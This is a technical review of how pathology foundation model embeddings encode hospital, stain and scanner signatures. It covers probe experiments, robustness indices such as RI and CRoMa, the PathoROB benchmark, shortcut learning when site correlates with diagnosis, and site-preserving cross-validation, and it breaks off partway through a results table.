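Every encoder's embeddings predicted the center more accurately than the cancer type. The comparison somewhat favors the center, since every tile carries its laboratory's stain but some tiles may not contain enough tissue detail to identify the cancer. SRA's low score for the center is less impressive than it looks, because its embeddings were also poor at identifying cancer.

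When de Jong and colleagues replaced logistic regression with a three-nearest-neighbor classifier, accuracy fell for both cancer type and center. Virchow2 was then the only encoder whose embeddings predicted cancer type more accurately than center, which again suggests that its center signature is present but not dominant.

The exact values are uncertain because tiles from the same slide may have been in both the training and test data. De Jong and colleagues describe five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set, but they don't mention keeping a slide's tiles together. If they assigned tiles at random, each test tile had on average about seven others from its own slide in the training data. Some of the 0.993 for Phikon-v2 could then come from recognizing slides rather than centers.

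In the table, encoders that predict the center well also tend to predict the cancer type well, and slide overlap could explain this too. De Jong and colleagues ask whether the cancer predictions rely on center features. In this dataset, though, the best guess of cancer type from the center alone is right for only 25% of tiles, no better than always answering "breast". If the slides overlapped, an encoder that makes individual slides recognizable would score higher on both tasks. So would an encoder that retains more detail of every kind.

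The Berlin and Amsterdam groups later worked together on PathoROB, a robustness benchmark published in June 2026. The 88–98% range that BIFOLD reports comes from this benchmark, which tested linear probes for 20 encoders on held-out test sets. The team balanced the combinations of tissue class and hospital, and repeated the test 20 times on each of three datasets, drawn from CAMELYON, TCGA and a collection of esophageal cancer. Each encoder's figure is an average over the three datasets, so the signature may be much weaker or stronger in one of them. The range overlaps with the earlier results, but the datasets and splits differ, so the results can't be compared directly over time. PathoROB does show that hospital prediction still works on a larger set of encoders and more kinds of tissue.

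### Scanner prediction from single blood cells

The same approach works on images of individual cells. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, 2026) used four public datasets of white blood cells, each from a different imaging system, one of which was a smartphone attached to a microscope. It tested 11 encoders, including models for blood cells, tissue and ordinary photographs.

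The datasets contain different proportions of each cell type, so a classifier could use cell type to guess an image's source. Sharma and Tapadiva therefore took 79 images of each of five cell types from every dataset, 1,580 in total, and trained linear classifiers on 70% of them. They also ran the scanner test separately within each cell type, so that differences between cell types could not help the classifier.

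| Prediction | Chance | Range over encoders | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, all cell types | 0.25 | 0.990–1.000 | 0.997 |
| Scanner, within one cell type | 0.25 | 0.974–0.999 | 0.990 |
| Cell type | 0.20 | 0.782–0.971 | 0.891 |

With shuffled labels, the scanner accuracy fell to 0.25, but that check can't rule out patient overlap between the training and test sets. The public datasets don't consistently identify patients, so Sharma and Tapadiva had to split by image, and cells from one person may have ended up in both sets. Each "scanner" label also corresponds to a whole dataset, with its own laboratory, staining and patients. The test shows that the source of a cell image can be decoded from its embedding, but it doesn't isolate the scanner's contribution.

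Sharma and Tapadiva then checked whether the strength of the signature predicts how well an encoder works on new data. They trained cell-type classifiers on one dataset and tested them on the other three. Across all 15 encoders in the study, the F1 score averaged over cell types was at least 0.98 on the original dataset but 34–72% lower on the others. On one of the new datasets, the encoders' scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.70. Among the 11 encoders in the scanner test, the rank correlation between how accurately the scanner could be predicted and how much performance fell was only about −0.09.

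A strong correlation was unlikely. The gap between an accuracy of 0.990 and 1.000 is about five images in a test set of 474, so chance could change the encoders' ranking. Probe accuracy can't help a developer choose between encoders when it is almost perfect for all of them.

### Decodable information that a classifier may not use

High probe accuracy shows that the embedding contains site information, but not that a diagnostic classifier uses it. If a scanner adds an offset $b$ to the embedding, the score of a linear classifier with weights $w$ changes by $w \cdot b$. This change is zero when $w$ is perpendicular to $b$, even if a probe can easily detect the offset.

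Sharma and Tapadiva tested whether cell-type classifiers trained on blood-cell embeddings rely on differences between datasets. They removed the directions along which the average embeddings of the four datasets differ. There are at most three such directions, so this removed only a small part of each embedding. They then retrained the classifiers on the original dataset. Performance on that dataset did not change, but the F1 score on the other datasets rose by 0.063 on average, which suggests that the original classifiers had partly relied on the removed directions.

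Removing average differences between datasets produced a gain of 0.145 for a small version of DINOv2 and close to zero for BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text. The gains differed this much even though the scanner could be predicted with at least 99% accuracy from either model's embeddings. The near-zero gain doesn't prove that BiomedCLIP's classifier was insensitive to the scanner, since the procedure could leave other differences in place.

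## Measuring whether biology or site organizes the embedding

Linear probes can identify the hospital from almost any pathology embedding, so it is more useful to compare encoders by whether tiles lie close together because they show the same tissue or because they come from the same hospital. This matters for software that searches an archive for similar cases or groups tiles without labels, because such software relies on distances between embeddings.

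### Distances within and across hospitals

Kömen and colleagues tested this in 2024 on CAMELYON16 with four encoders (CTransPath, Phikon, UNI and Virchow). They picked a random tumor tile and measured its distance to 1,000 tiles from its own slide, 5,000 tiles from five other cancer slides at the same hospital, and 5,000 tiles from five cancer slides at the other hospital. Half the tiles from each slide showed tumor and half showed normal tissue.

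Distance from the reference tumor tile varied with hospital as well as tissue. Within the reference tile's own slide, tumor tiles were closer than normal ones, but on the other slides the distances to tumor and normal tiles largely overlapped. The nearest tiles from the same hospital were clearly closer than the nearest from the other hospital, and tumor tiles from the other hospital were about as far away as normal tiles from the same hospital. A clustering algorithm would therefore be unlikely to group the tumor tiles of both hospitals together.

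But a single reference tile may be unusual, and the experiment gives no score for comparing encoders. Later methods make a similar comparison for every tile in a dataset.

### Four types of neighbor

These methods rank a tile's neighbors by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Each neighbor has the same biological class as the tile or a different one, and comes from the same site or a different one. Researchers choose which label defines the biological class, such as tumor versus normal or cancer type. In the abbreviations below, the first letter stands for biology and the second for site.

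| Type | Biology | Site | Example, for a tumor tile from Utrecht |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS | same | same | tumor tile from Utrecht |
| SO | same | other | tumor tile from Radboud |
| OS | other | same | normal tile from Utrecht |
| OO | other | other | normal tile from Radboud |

Only SO and OS neighbors help separate the two influences. An SO neighbor shows the same tissue but comes from another hospital, so its closeness suggests that tissue matters more. The hospital seems to matter more when a neighbor is OS, because it shows different tissue but comes from the same hospital. An SS neighbor shares both properties and could be close for either reason, while an OO neighbor shares neither.

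### Two versions of the robustness index

de Jong and colleagues introduced the first robustness index in 2025. They took the 50 nearest neighbors of every tile and divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same medical center:

$$R = \frac{SS + SO}{SS + OS}.$$

On the 2,000 TCGA tiles, Virchow2 scored 1.2, UNI2 and Virchow 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, meaning that neighbors shared the cancer type more often than they shared the center.

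The ratio is difficult to interpret. De Jong and colleagues' dataset limits it to about 4, although they write that it would approach infinity in an ideal embedding. Even if all of a tile's neighbors shared its cancer type and the centers mixed freely, about a quarter of them would come from the same center by chance. On average, a tile shares its cancer type with 21% of the dataset and its center with 21%, so an embedding that placed tiles at random would score about 1, which is higher than most of the encoders scored.

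SS neighbors also pull the ratio toward 1, since they count in both the numerator and the denominator. The formula doesn't exclude tiles from the same slide, so up to nine of a tile's 50 neighbors could be SS neighbors of this kind. The later version, which *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* also uses, leaves SS neighbors out:

$$RI = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}.$$

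It ranges from 0, when every informative neighbor shares only the site, to 1, when every informative neighbor shares only the biology.

Suppose a tile's ten nearest neighbors are 4 SS, 3 SO, 2 OS and 1 OO. The 2025 ratio is (4 + 3)/(4 + 2) = 7/6, or about 1.17, and the later index is 3/(3 + 2) = 0.6. Adding 40 SS neighbors would lower the ratio to 47/46, or about 1.02, but leave the later index at 0.6.

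### The PathoROB benchmark

The later index is the main score of PathoROB. According to BIFOLD, the benchmark has four datasets with around 100,000 tiles, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centers. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) describes how the datasets are built.

| Dataset | Biological classes | Sites | Tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
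| Camelyon | tumor and normal lymph node tissue | 2 | 20,400 |
| TCGA 4×4 | 4 cancer types | 4 | 5,760 |
| TCGA 2×2 | 21 cancer types, two at a time | 26, two at a time | 112,800, counting repeats |
| Tolkach-ESCA | 6 tissue classes from the esophagus | 3 | 9,000 |

Every combination of class and site has the same number of tiles. TCGA 2×2 consists of 94 small datasets, each with two cancer types from two centers and 300 tiles per combination. This design lets the benchmark use centers that have only two cancer types in common.

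The number of neighbors, k, differs between datasets. For each encoder, the procedure finds the k at which a nearest-neighbor classifier best predicts the biological class, then applies the median of these values to all encoders. The benchmark's defaults are 61 for TCGA 2×2, 11 for Camelyon and 46 for Tolkach-ESCA. Tiles from the same slide don't count as neighbors.

Filiot and colleagues ran the benchmark in July 2026 on ten encoders, before and after fine-tuning. The table shows the scores before fine-tuning for nine of them. GenBio-PathFM is a 2026 encoder with 1.1 billion parameters, and H0-mini is a small network trained to imitate H-optimus-0.

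| Encoder | TCGA 2×2 | Camelyon | Tolkach-ESCA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.838 | 0.862 | 0.959 | 0.886 |
| Virchow2 | 0.822 | 0.799 | 0.954 | 0.858 |
| H0-mini | 0.794 | 0.717 | 0.932 | 0.814 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.812 | 0.703 | 0.918 | 0.811 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.858 | 0.478 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| UNI2 | 0.803 | 0.544 | 0.923 | 0.757 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.737 | 0.382 | 0.746 | 0.622 |
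| Phikon | 0.623 | 0.011 | 0.795 | 0.476 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.619 | 0.019 | 0.768 | 0.469 |

The scores are reproducible. In November 2026, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* reported averages within 0.003 of these for Virchow2, Midnight-12k, UNI2 and Phikon-v2. The average for H-optimus-0 differed by 0.011. The range is also close to the 0.463 to 0.877 that *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) gives for the benchmark's original 20 encoders.

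Most of the spread comes from Camelyon. Phikon-v2's score of 0.019 there means that about 98% of the informative neighbors came from the same hospital but showed the other kind of tissue. In BIFOLD's two-dimensional plots of Camelyon tiles, Phikon-v2's embeddings also separate first by hospital, while Virchow2's separate first into tumor and normal. Filiot and colleagues clustered Phikon-v2's embeddings of tiles from five Dutch hospitals and compared the clusters with the known labels using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The index was 0.46 for hospital and 0.00 for tumor status.

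Scores are much higher on Tolkach-ESCA than on Camelyon, probably because Tolkach-ESCA has a weaker site signature. When Grisi and colleagues predicted the site from each tile's nearest neighbors, accuracy across 20 encoders was 54–94% on Tolkach-ESCA and 91–100% on Camelyon. Accuracy in predicting the biological class was similar on the two datasets.

The datasets also have different chance levels. On Camelyon, a tile has equal numbers of possible SO and OS neighbors, so a random embedding would score about 0.5. On Tolkach-ESCA, a tile has 1,000 possible SO neighbors (one class at two other sites) and 2,500 possible OS neighbors (five other classes at one site), so a random embedding would score about 0.29. An average over the datasets therefore combines scores with different baselines. It can also hide large differences between datasets. For example, Midnight-12k and UNI2 have almost the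 same average but different strengths.

### Tiles that the index leaves out

A tile affects the robustness index only if at least one of its k nearest neighbors is SO or OS. Grisi and colleagues found that only 10–46% of Camelyon tiles met this condition, depending on the encoder.

Most Camelyon tiles are left out because of how the benchmark chooses k. A nearest-neighbor classifier for tumor works best with a small k, and most of a tile's closest neighbors share both its tissue and its hospital (SS). On Camelyon, 86–93% of the 11 nearest neighbors were SS. A tile counts only if its k nearest neighbors include one that shares just its tissue (SO) or just its hospital (OS). The first such neighbor typically appeared at about rank 149, so k would need to be in the hundreds to include most tiles. On the other datasets, Grisi and colleagues used k = 71 for TCGA 4×4 and k = 61 for Tolkach-ESCA,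 and 67–100% of tiles counted.

Different encoders' scores on Camelyon are therefore based on different tiles. UNI's score depends on 9.6% of the tiles, and CONCH v1.5's on 46.3%. These tiles are also probably atypical, because each has an unusually close neighbor from another class or hospital.

The index also ignores distance within the neighborhood. To test whether this matters, Grisi and colleagues built a variant called MaRI, which gives each SO or OS neighbor at distance $d$ the weight

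$$w = e^{-d/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the encoder's median distance to such neighbors. Close neighbors then count more than distant ones. The change made little difference. On Camelyon, no pathology encoder's score moved by more than 0.07, and the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.99. Weighting can change the balance within a neighborhood only if it contains both SO and OS neighbors, which was true of about 5% of the tiles that counted.

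### A margin for every tile

Grisi and colleagues therefore developed a score that doesn't use a fixed neighborhood. For each tile, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa) finds the five nearest SO neighbors and the five nearest OS neighbors, however far away they are. It then compares their mean distances, $d_{SO}$ and $d_{OS}$:

$$\text{CRoMa} = \frac{d_{OS} - d_{SO}}{d_{OS} + d_{SO}}.$$

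If the OS neighbors lie at a mean distance of 0.30 and the SO neighbors at 0.20, the margin is 0.10/0.50 = 0.2. A positive margin means that the same tissue from another hospital is closer than different tissue from the same hospital, and a negative margin means the reverse. Multiplying all distances by the same number leaves the margin unchanged, so an encoder doesn't score higher just because its distances are generally larger. The team used m = 5 neighbors per type for every encoder and dataset, and the ranking barely changed when they tried values from 1 to 20.

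The table compares the two scores on Camelyon for ten of the 20 encoders. Hospital accuracy is the share of tiles whose nearest neighbors correctly predict the hospital. The last column is the mean margin of the 10% of tiles with the lowest margins.

| Encoder | Hospital accuracy | RI | Tiles counted in RI | Median margin | Tiles with margin ≤ 0 | Lowest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 95.7% | 0.806 | 31.4% | 0.20 | 12.9% | −0.11 |
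| CONCH | 95.4% | 0.662 | 35.9% | 0.20 | 22.5% | −0.20 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 92.7% | 0.842 | 38.3% | 0.19 | 9.2% | −0.07 |
| Midnight-12k | 97.7% | 0.478 | 19.8% | 0.11 | 35.4% | −0.35 |
| H-optimus-1 | 97.8% | 0.664 | 17.2% | 0.08 | 21.9% | −0.14 |
| UNI2 | 98.6% | 0.515 | 13.0% | 0.04 | 37.0% | −0.21 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 99.0% | 0.375 | 14.4% | 0.01 | 47.0% | −0.19 |
| UNI | 99.9% | 0.108 | 9.6% | −0.03 | 65.1% | −0.22 |
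| Phikon-v2 | 99.9% | 0.019 | 16.9% | −0.21 | 93.2% | −0.50 |
| Hibou-L | 100.0% | 0.013 | 12.1% | −0.44 | 99.3% | −0.66 |

Thirteen of the 20 encoders had a positive median, which means that tissue mattered more than hospital for a typical tile. At the other extreme, a typical tile in Hibou-L had about 9,000 other tiles closer to it than the nearest tile of the same class from the other hospital.

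The margin and the robustness index (RI) rank encoders similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but the two measures can differ on individual encoders. CONCH and H-optimus-1 have almost the same RI, yet CONCH's median margin is more than twice as high.

The margin's main advantage over a single pooled score is that it shows how tiles vary. For all 20 encoders, the lowest tenth of tiles has a negative mean margin, and this is also true on TCGA 4×4 and Tolkach-ESCA. Virchow2 and CONCH have the same median margin on Camelyon, but CONCH has nearly twice as many tiles for which biology doesn't dominate.

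A tile may have a negative margin because it contains little tissue specific to its class, not because the encoder handles the site badly. A patch of connective tissue, for example, looks much the same in lung and colon cancer, so even a small stain difference could determine which neighbors are closest. Grisi and colleagues suggest checking whether low-margin tiles come mainly from certain tissue subtypes, hospitals or patient groups, but they have not yet done so.

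The ranking of encoders was similar across the three datasets, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. The main exception was Midnight-12k, which placed seventh on Camelyon and first on the other two. Its developers trained it only on TCGA slides, so Grisi and colleagues checked whether overlap with the training data explained its lead. In the full Tolkach-ESCA collection, its median margin was 0.82 on TCGA cases and 0.60 on cases from other sources, a larger difference than for any other encoder. However, every encoder had a higher margin on the TCGA cases, including a version of DINOv2 trained on photographs, and Midnight-12k still led on the other cases. The overlap probably enlarges its lead but doesn't fully account for it.

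### How closely the scores follow site prediction

The robustness index, MaRI and CRoMa all closely track a simpler measurement, the accuracy of predicting a tile's hospital from its nearest neighbors. On Camelyon, their rank correlations with this accuracy were between −0.94 and −0.95, so encoders with higher hospital accuracy tended to score lower. Part of this correlation arises because the hospital prediction and the scores depend on many of the same distances.

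The link is especially strong on Camelyon because the encoders barely differ in how well they separate tumor from normal tissue, with nearest-neighbor accuracies of 93–99%. CONCH and Hibou-L both reached 97%, yet their median margins are 0.20 and −0.44. On this dataset, a nearest-neighbor hospital test would rank the encoders in almost the same order as the median margin.

Site prediction alone can mislead when encoders differ more in how well they capture biology. On TCGA 4×4, nearest neighbors predicted the center with 71% accuracy for Prost40M, a small prostate encoder, and 73% for UNI2. But Prost40M had a much lower RI (0.464, compared with 0.711 for UNI2) because its neighbors predicted the cancer type with only 64% accuracy, compared with 85% for UNI2.

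A good robustness score also doesn't guarantee a useful encoder. On Camelyon, the version of DINOv2 trained on photographs had an RI of 0.561, above UNI2's 0.515. But nearest-neighbor classification with its embeddings separated tumor from normal tissue with 92% accuracy, compared with 99% for UNI2. Robustness scores measure the balance between biology and site, so developers need to read them alongside accuracy on the diagnostic task.

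The scores are related to how well diagnostic tools perform. When Grisi and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which site and diagnosis were correlated, encoders with higher median margins lost less accuracy.

### Whole-slide embeddings

Combining a slide's tile embeddings into a single embedding can change the balance between biology and site. Averaging, the simplest method, reduces random differences between tiles but leaves a constant offset from the scanner or stain unchanged. If the tumor covers only a small part of the slide, averaging also dilutes the evidence of disease.

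*Do Center Biases Propagate?* applied the robustness index to averaged slide embeddings from six tile encoders, using skin, breast and lung slides. A separate score, FM-SI, measured how strongly the slides clustered by center. The two scores agreed. The vision-language models CONCH and KEEP did best, and an encoder from Kaiko had the strongest clustering by center, followed by H-optimus-1. On Camelyon tiles, however, H-optimus-1 had a higher median margin than UNI2. The two comparisons differ in both dataset and averaging, so the reason for this reversal is unclear, but a ranking based on tiles may not hold for slides.

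To test four slide-level encoders, Grisi and colleagues built PCaBiop, a set of 1,000 prostate biopsies from Radboud in the Netherlands and Karolinska in Sweden, with 250 benign and 250 cancerous from each. The accuracies below come from nearest-neighbor classifiers. MOOZY is a recent slide encoder trained on public data.

| Slide encoder | Cancer accuracy | Hospital accuracy | RI | Median margin | Slides with margin ≤ 0 |
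|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 96.8% | 98.7% | 0.281 | 0.26 | 28.8% |
| MOOZY | 97.1% | 99.5% | 0.236 | −0.02 | 53.5% |
| TITAN | 91.5% | 100.0% | 0.015 | −0.30 | 89.5% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 71.6% | 99.5% | 0.014 | −0.41 | 99.0% |

The hospital was almost perfectly predictable from all four embeddings, but only PRISM had a clearly positive margin. PRISM's robustness index (RI) of 0.281 suggests that the hospital dominates, while its margin suggests that biology does. The RI can be misleading when few samples count, and here it used only three neighbors per slide, with an SO or OS neighbor among them for 10.1% of the slides. The margin is the better guide here because it covers all 1,000 slides.

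Grisi and colleagues then replaced the two-way label with six grades, from benign to the most aggressive cancer, and enlarged the set to 3,000 biopsies. Each slide now has 250 possible SO neighbors (its own grade at the other hospital) but 1,250 possible OS neighbors (the five other grades at its own hospital). To keep this imbalance from lowering the margins, they compared the grades two at a time and took the median over all 15 pairs.

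All four encoders then had negative median margins: −0.09 for MOOZY, −0.14 for PRISM, −0.39 for TITAN and −0.47 for Prov-GigaPath. MOOZY's lead may be partly due to its training data, which included the public collection that supplied these biopsies. Grading plausibly lowers the margins because neighboring grades can look much more alike than cancer and benign tissue do. But the two sets also contain different biopsies, so the finer labels may not explain the whole drop.

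## From site signature to wrong prediction

A site signature can lead to wrong diagnoses in two ways. When diagnosis and hospital correlate in the training data, the classifier can learn to treat the hospital as evidence of disease. When all the training slides come from one laboratory, the classifier cannot learn this correlation, but slides from other laboratories have shifted embeddings, which can move a patient's score across the decision threshold. Most controlled experiments test the learned correlation, while tests on real hospital data usually mix the two effects.

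### How the hospital becomes evidence of disease

Suppose hospitals A and B supply equal numbers of training tiles. A share $p$ of hospital A's tiles shows tumor, and a share $1-p$ of hospital B's. Suppose also that the embedding identifies the hospital with certainty and that the tissue itself looks the same at both. By Bayes' theorem, the best possible classifier for these data computes

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{tumor})}{P(\text{normal})} = T \pm \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

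where $T$ is the evidence from the tissue. The sign is plus for hospital A and minus for hospital B. If $p$ is 0.5, the site term is zero. If $p$ is 0.83, the term is 1.6, and a tile from hospital A with completely neutral tissue gets an 83% probability of tumor.

This is sound as long as the correlation lasts, because tumor is more common in hospital A's tiles. Errors begin when the tumor rate changes. If tumor becomes rare at hospital A, the classifier still adds 1.6 to the score of every tile from there. At a third hospital, it raises or lowers scores depending on whether the local stain looks more like A's or B's, although neither hospital's tumor rate applies to the new patients.

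Real classifiers deviate from this ideal, partly because training usually penalizes large weights. A feature that varies strongly between tiles needs only a small weight to change the score, so using a dominant site signature incurs a smaller penalty than using a faint one. Kömen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their results, citing evidence that networks tend to rely on easily available features even when others predict the label better.

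### CAMELYON16 with the hospitals reversed

Their experiment used 14 slides from each of the two CAMELYON16 hospitals. They trained linear probes to separate tumor tiles from normal ones on four mixes of 30,000 tiles. They tested every probe on 5,000 normal tiles from Radboud and 5,000 tumor tiles from Utrecht, the opposite of the pattern in the training data.

The last two columns of the table, calculated with the formula above, give the site term for Radboud and the accuracy an ideal classifier would reach on the reversed test. The accuracy figures assume that the classifier could get 95% from the tissue alone and that the tissue evidence is normally distributed.

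| Tumor share, Radboud / Utrecht | Radboud tiles, tumor / normal | Utrecht tiles, tumor / normal | Site term | Ideal accuracy on reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 7,500 / 7,500 | 7,500 / 7,500 | 0 | 95% |
| 0.67 / 0.33 | 10,000 / 5,000 | 5,000 / 10,000 | 0.69 | 92% |
| 0.83 / 0.17 | 12,500 / 2,500 | 2,500 / 12,500 | 1.61 | 88% |
| 1 / 0 | 15,000 / 0 | 0 / 15,000 | infinite | 0% |

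With the balanced mix, the real probes were more than 90% accurate. Accuracy was substantially lower with the 0.83/0.17 mix and fell to roughly 20–50%, worse than guessing, with the 1/0 mix. Every wrong answer on this test set is the label paired with the tile's hospital during training, so an accuracy of 20% means that the probe gave 80% of the tiles that label.

In the 1/0 mix, "tumor" and "from Radboud" are the same label, so the training data gave the probe no basis for learning one rather than the other. The result shows only that the hospital was often easier to pick up. The 0.83/0.17 mix is a fairer test because it includes 5,000 counterexamples, such as tumor tiles from Utrecht.

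Virchow and UNI did slightly better than the older encoders on the intermediate mixes, even though their embeddings contain stronger site signatures. Kömen and colleagues leave the reason open. Based on the formula, it may be that the site term can't grow any further once the hospital is fully decodable, while better tissue evidence outweighs it more often. With the 0.83/0.17 mix, an ideal classifier that reaches 99% from tissue alone would get about 98%, compared with 88% for one that starts at 95%.

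The experiment is small, with a test set that works out to about four slides at 2,500 tiles per slide. Five repetitions reduce the uncertainty, but the large drop is still more reliable than the differences between encoders.

### Tracing errors to same-center neighbors

de Jong and colleagues looked for the influence of the medical center in individual mistakes. They used a nearest-neighbor classifier, which makes it possible to see exactly which training tiles caused each error. For every tile with a wrong prediction, they took the neighbors that belonged to the wrongly predicted cancer type and counted how many came from the tile's own center. They called these neighbors same-center confounders.

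The analysis covered only breast and colon cancer, the two types for which all five centers had tiles. If the center had no influence, about 20% of the misleading neighbors would come from the same center as the query tile. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbors did. The share was above chance for every encoder but varied widely.

Tiles from the same slide may have inflated the study's center predictions, but they can't explain this result. All tiles from one slide have the same cancer type, so a misleading neighbor always comes from a different slide.

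The percentage describes the errors that occur without measuring how many there are, and it doesn't prove that the center caused them. A tile of plain connective tissue might get the wrong label even without the site signature, and removing the signature would then change the tile's neighbors without correcting the prediction.

### Increasing the correlation step by step

PathoROB includes a more gradual version of the biased-training experiment. It measures the correlation between site and class with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. With two hospitals and two classes of equal size, V is the difference between the two hospitals' tumor shares, so the four CAMELYON16 mixes above correspond to 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. The total number of training tiles and the overall share of each class and hospital stay the same. The test set is balanced rather than reversed,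 so a probe that used only the hospital would get 50% right instead of 0%.

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong et al., 2025) reports that embeddings with low robustness can cause major diagnostic errors. More robust encoders and later corrections reduced the risk considerably but did not remove it. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, a prostate cancer benchmark, reports that combining stain normalization with batch correction still left some loss of performance across centers.

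Grisi and colleagues repeated this sweep for 20 tile encoders to find out whether their margin, CRoMa, predicts the damage. They first changed how the loss is calculated. If accuracy on a two-class task falls from 0.95 to 0.792, or from 0.60 to 0.50, the relative loss is the same 16.7%. But the second classifier has lost everything it had learned, because 0.50 is chance. Their score therefore divides the change by the accuracy above chance that was available at the start:

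$$g(V) = \frac{a(V) - a(0)}{a(0) - a_{\text{chance}}},$$

where $a(V)$ is the accuracy after training at correlation $V$. The two classifiers then score −0.35 and −1. Averaging $g$ over the whole range of $V$ gives one number per encoder. The table shows the rank correlation between that number and the encoder's median CRoMa. A high value means that encoders with larger margins lost less.

| Dataset | Test on training centers | Test on unseen centers |
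|---|---|---|
| Camelyon | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| TCGA 4×4 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Tolkach-ESCA | 0.93 | 0.77 |

A developer can therefore estimate an encoder's susceptibility to shortcuts before training any diagnostic tool. The margin has no clear advantage over the simpler robustness index for this purpose, since the index reached 0.86–0.92 on the training centers. Both measures are less informative about unseen centers, where accuracy also depends on how well the classifier generalizes to unfamiliar images.

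The four slide encoders showed a similar pattern on prostate biopsies. The hospital could be predicted almost perfectly from each encoder's embeddings, but the average performance loss at the training hospitals varied widely: 6.5% for MOOZY, 7.8% for PRISM, 18.9% for TITAN and 24.5% for Prov-GigaPath. On biopsies from a third source, MOOZY's performance rose by 4.8% on average, while the other three lost 8–13%.

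### How strong the correlation is in real data

The engineered mixes are more extreme than many real datasets. The table compares them using odds ratios, the odds of a diagnosis at one hospital divided by the odds at the other, so 1 means no correlation between hospital and diagnosis. The table includes CAMELYON16 in its original composition and a skin cancer collection from two Spanish hospitals, which Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025) used to compare encoders in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*. The ratios are calculated from the published slide and tile counts.

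| Data | Diagnosis | Odds ratio between hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON16, original slides | tumor | 1.2 |
| Spanish skin slides | dermatofibroma | 1.7 |
| Spanish skin slides | leiomyoma | 2.0 |
| CAMELYON16, 0.67/0.33 mix | tumor | 4 |
| CAMELYON16, 0.83/0.17 mix | tumor | 25 |
| CAMELYON16, 1/0 mix | tumor | infinite |

In the Spanish collection, a classifier gains little from recognizing the hospital. Dermatofibroma is the most common diagnosis at both hospitals, so the best guess based on the hospital alone is the same.

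Some real collections are much more biased. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* points out that each tissue-source code in TCGA stands for one institution and one cancer type. The code therefore predicts the cancer type perfectly. The bias in the images is weaker, because some institutions supplied several cancer types under different codes. A developer who combines a cancer center's slides with healthy tissue from another laboratory can come close to the 1/0 mix. Chest X-ray datasets assembled from separate sources have had the same problem.

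A reversed test set is also a worst case, because the hospital cue is misleading for every tile. At a new hospital, the learned cue will usually be wrong for some patients and right for others, so the drop in performance should be smaller. It is also harder to notice, because researchers know the exact correlation in a dataset they engineered, but in practice the stain may correlate with age, disease stage or ancestry, and the relevant variable may be unrecorded.

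### Keeping each site in one fold

Howard and colleagues studied this kind of natural bias in 2021, using TCGA slides from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer. Survival, gene mutations and tumor stage all varied between the submitting sites. They found that ordinary cross-validation, in which slides from one site appear in both training and test data, overestimated accuracy.

Their remedy is to keep each site entirely in one fold. A random assignment of sites would often leave the folds unbalanced, for instance with most of the late-stage patients in one of them. Howard and colleagues therefore treat the assignment as an optimization problem, which they solve with quadratic programming. In general form, it looks for the assignment that minimizes

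$$\sum_{f=1}^{F}\sum_{c}\left(\sum_{s} n_{s,c}\,x_{s,f} - \frac{N_c}{F}\right)^2,$$

where $n_{s,c}$ is the number of patients at site $s$ with outcome $c$, $N_c$ is the total with that outcome, and $F$ is the number of folds. The variable $x_{s,f}$ is 1 if site $s$ goes into fold $f$ and 0 otherwise, and each site must go into exactly one fold. The sum is smallest when every fold has its fair share of each outcome.

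Site-preserving folds stop the shortcut from raising the test score, but the classifier can still learn it from the training folds. A lower score under these folds is also ambiguous, because it could reflect the loss of the shortcut, the unfamiliar stains, or both.

The method needs enough sites for each outcome. If only one hospital supplied a rare tumor, that tumor will be missing from either the training or the test data. Comparisons between cancer types in TCGA should also group slides by institution rather than by tissue-source code. Otherwise, a laboratory's lung slides may be in the training data and its breast slides in the test data, which accidentally recreates the reversed test.

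### Diagnostic accuracy at several hospitals

The Spanish skin collection has 621 slides of six tumor types that pathologists find hard to tell apart. Valencia scanned its slides with a Roche device and Granada used a Philips one. Meseguer and colleagues compared eight encoders, using a classifier with attention-based aggregation and a simpler one that assigns each slide to the diagnosis with the most similar average embedding. Virchow2 did best, with a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the six diagnoses) of 86.8% for the attention-based classifier and 77.8% for the simpler one.

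Encoders whose embeddings clustered more strongly by hospital tended to be less accurate. The clustering statistically explained 43% of the variation in accuracy between encoders for the simpler method and 35% for attention. The difference fits the expectation that a site signature affects distance-based methods more. But with only eight encoders, the trend may depend heavily on PLIP, which had both the strongest clustering and the lowest accuracy. PLIP was trained on pathology images and captions posted on Twitter, and the quality of those data could explain both. The folds contained slides from both hospitals, so the results don't show how accurate the classifiers would be at a third hospital.

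Chai and colleagues tested that situation with soft-tissue tumors. They trained classifiers for 14 diagnoses on 835 slides from the Royal National Orthopaedic Hospital in London, all stained there. One test set came from the same laboratory, and the other had 813 slides stained at 74 institutions. Both sets were scanned with the same scanner model. The accuracies below are averages over the 14 diagnoses. ResNet50 is an older type of network that the team trained directly on the slides.

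| Model | Same laboratory | 74 institutions | Change in points | Significant gain from adding 121 varied slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TITAN | 93.2% | 86.9% | −6.3 | no |
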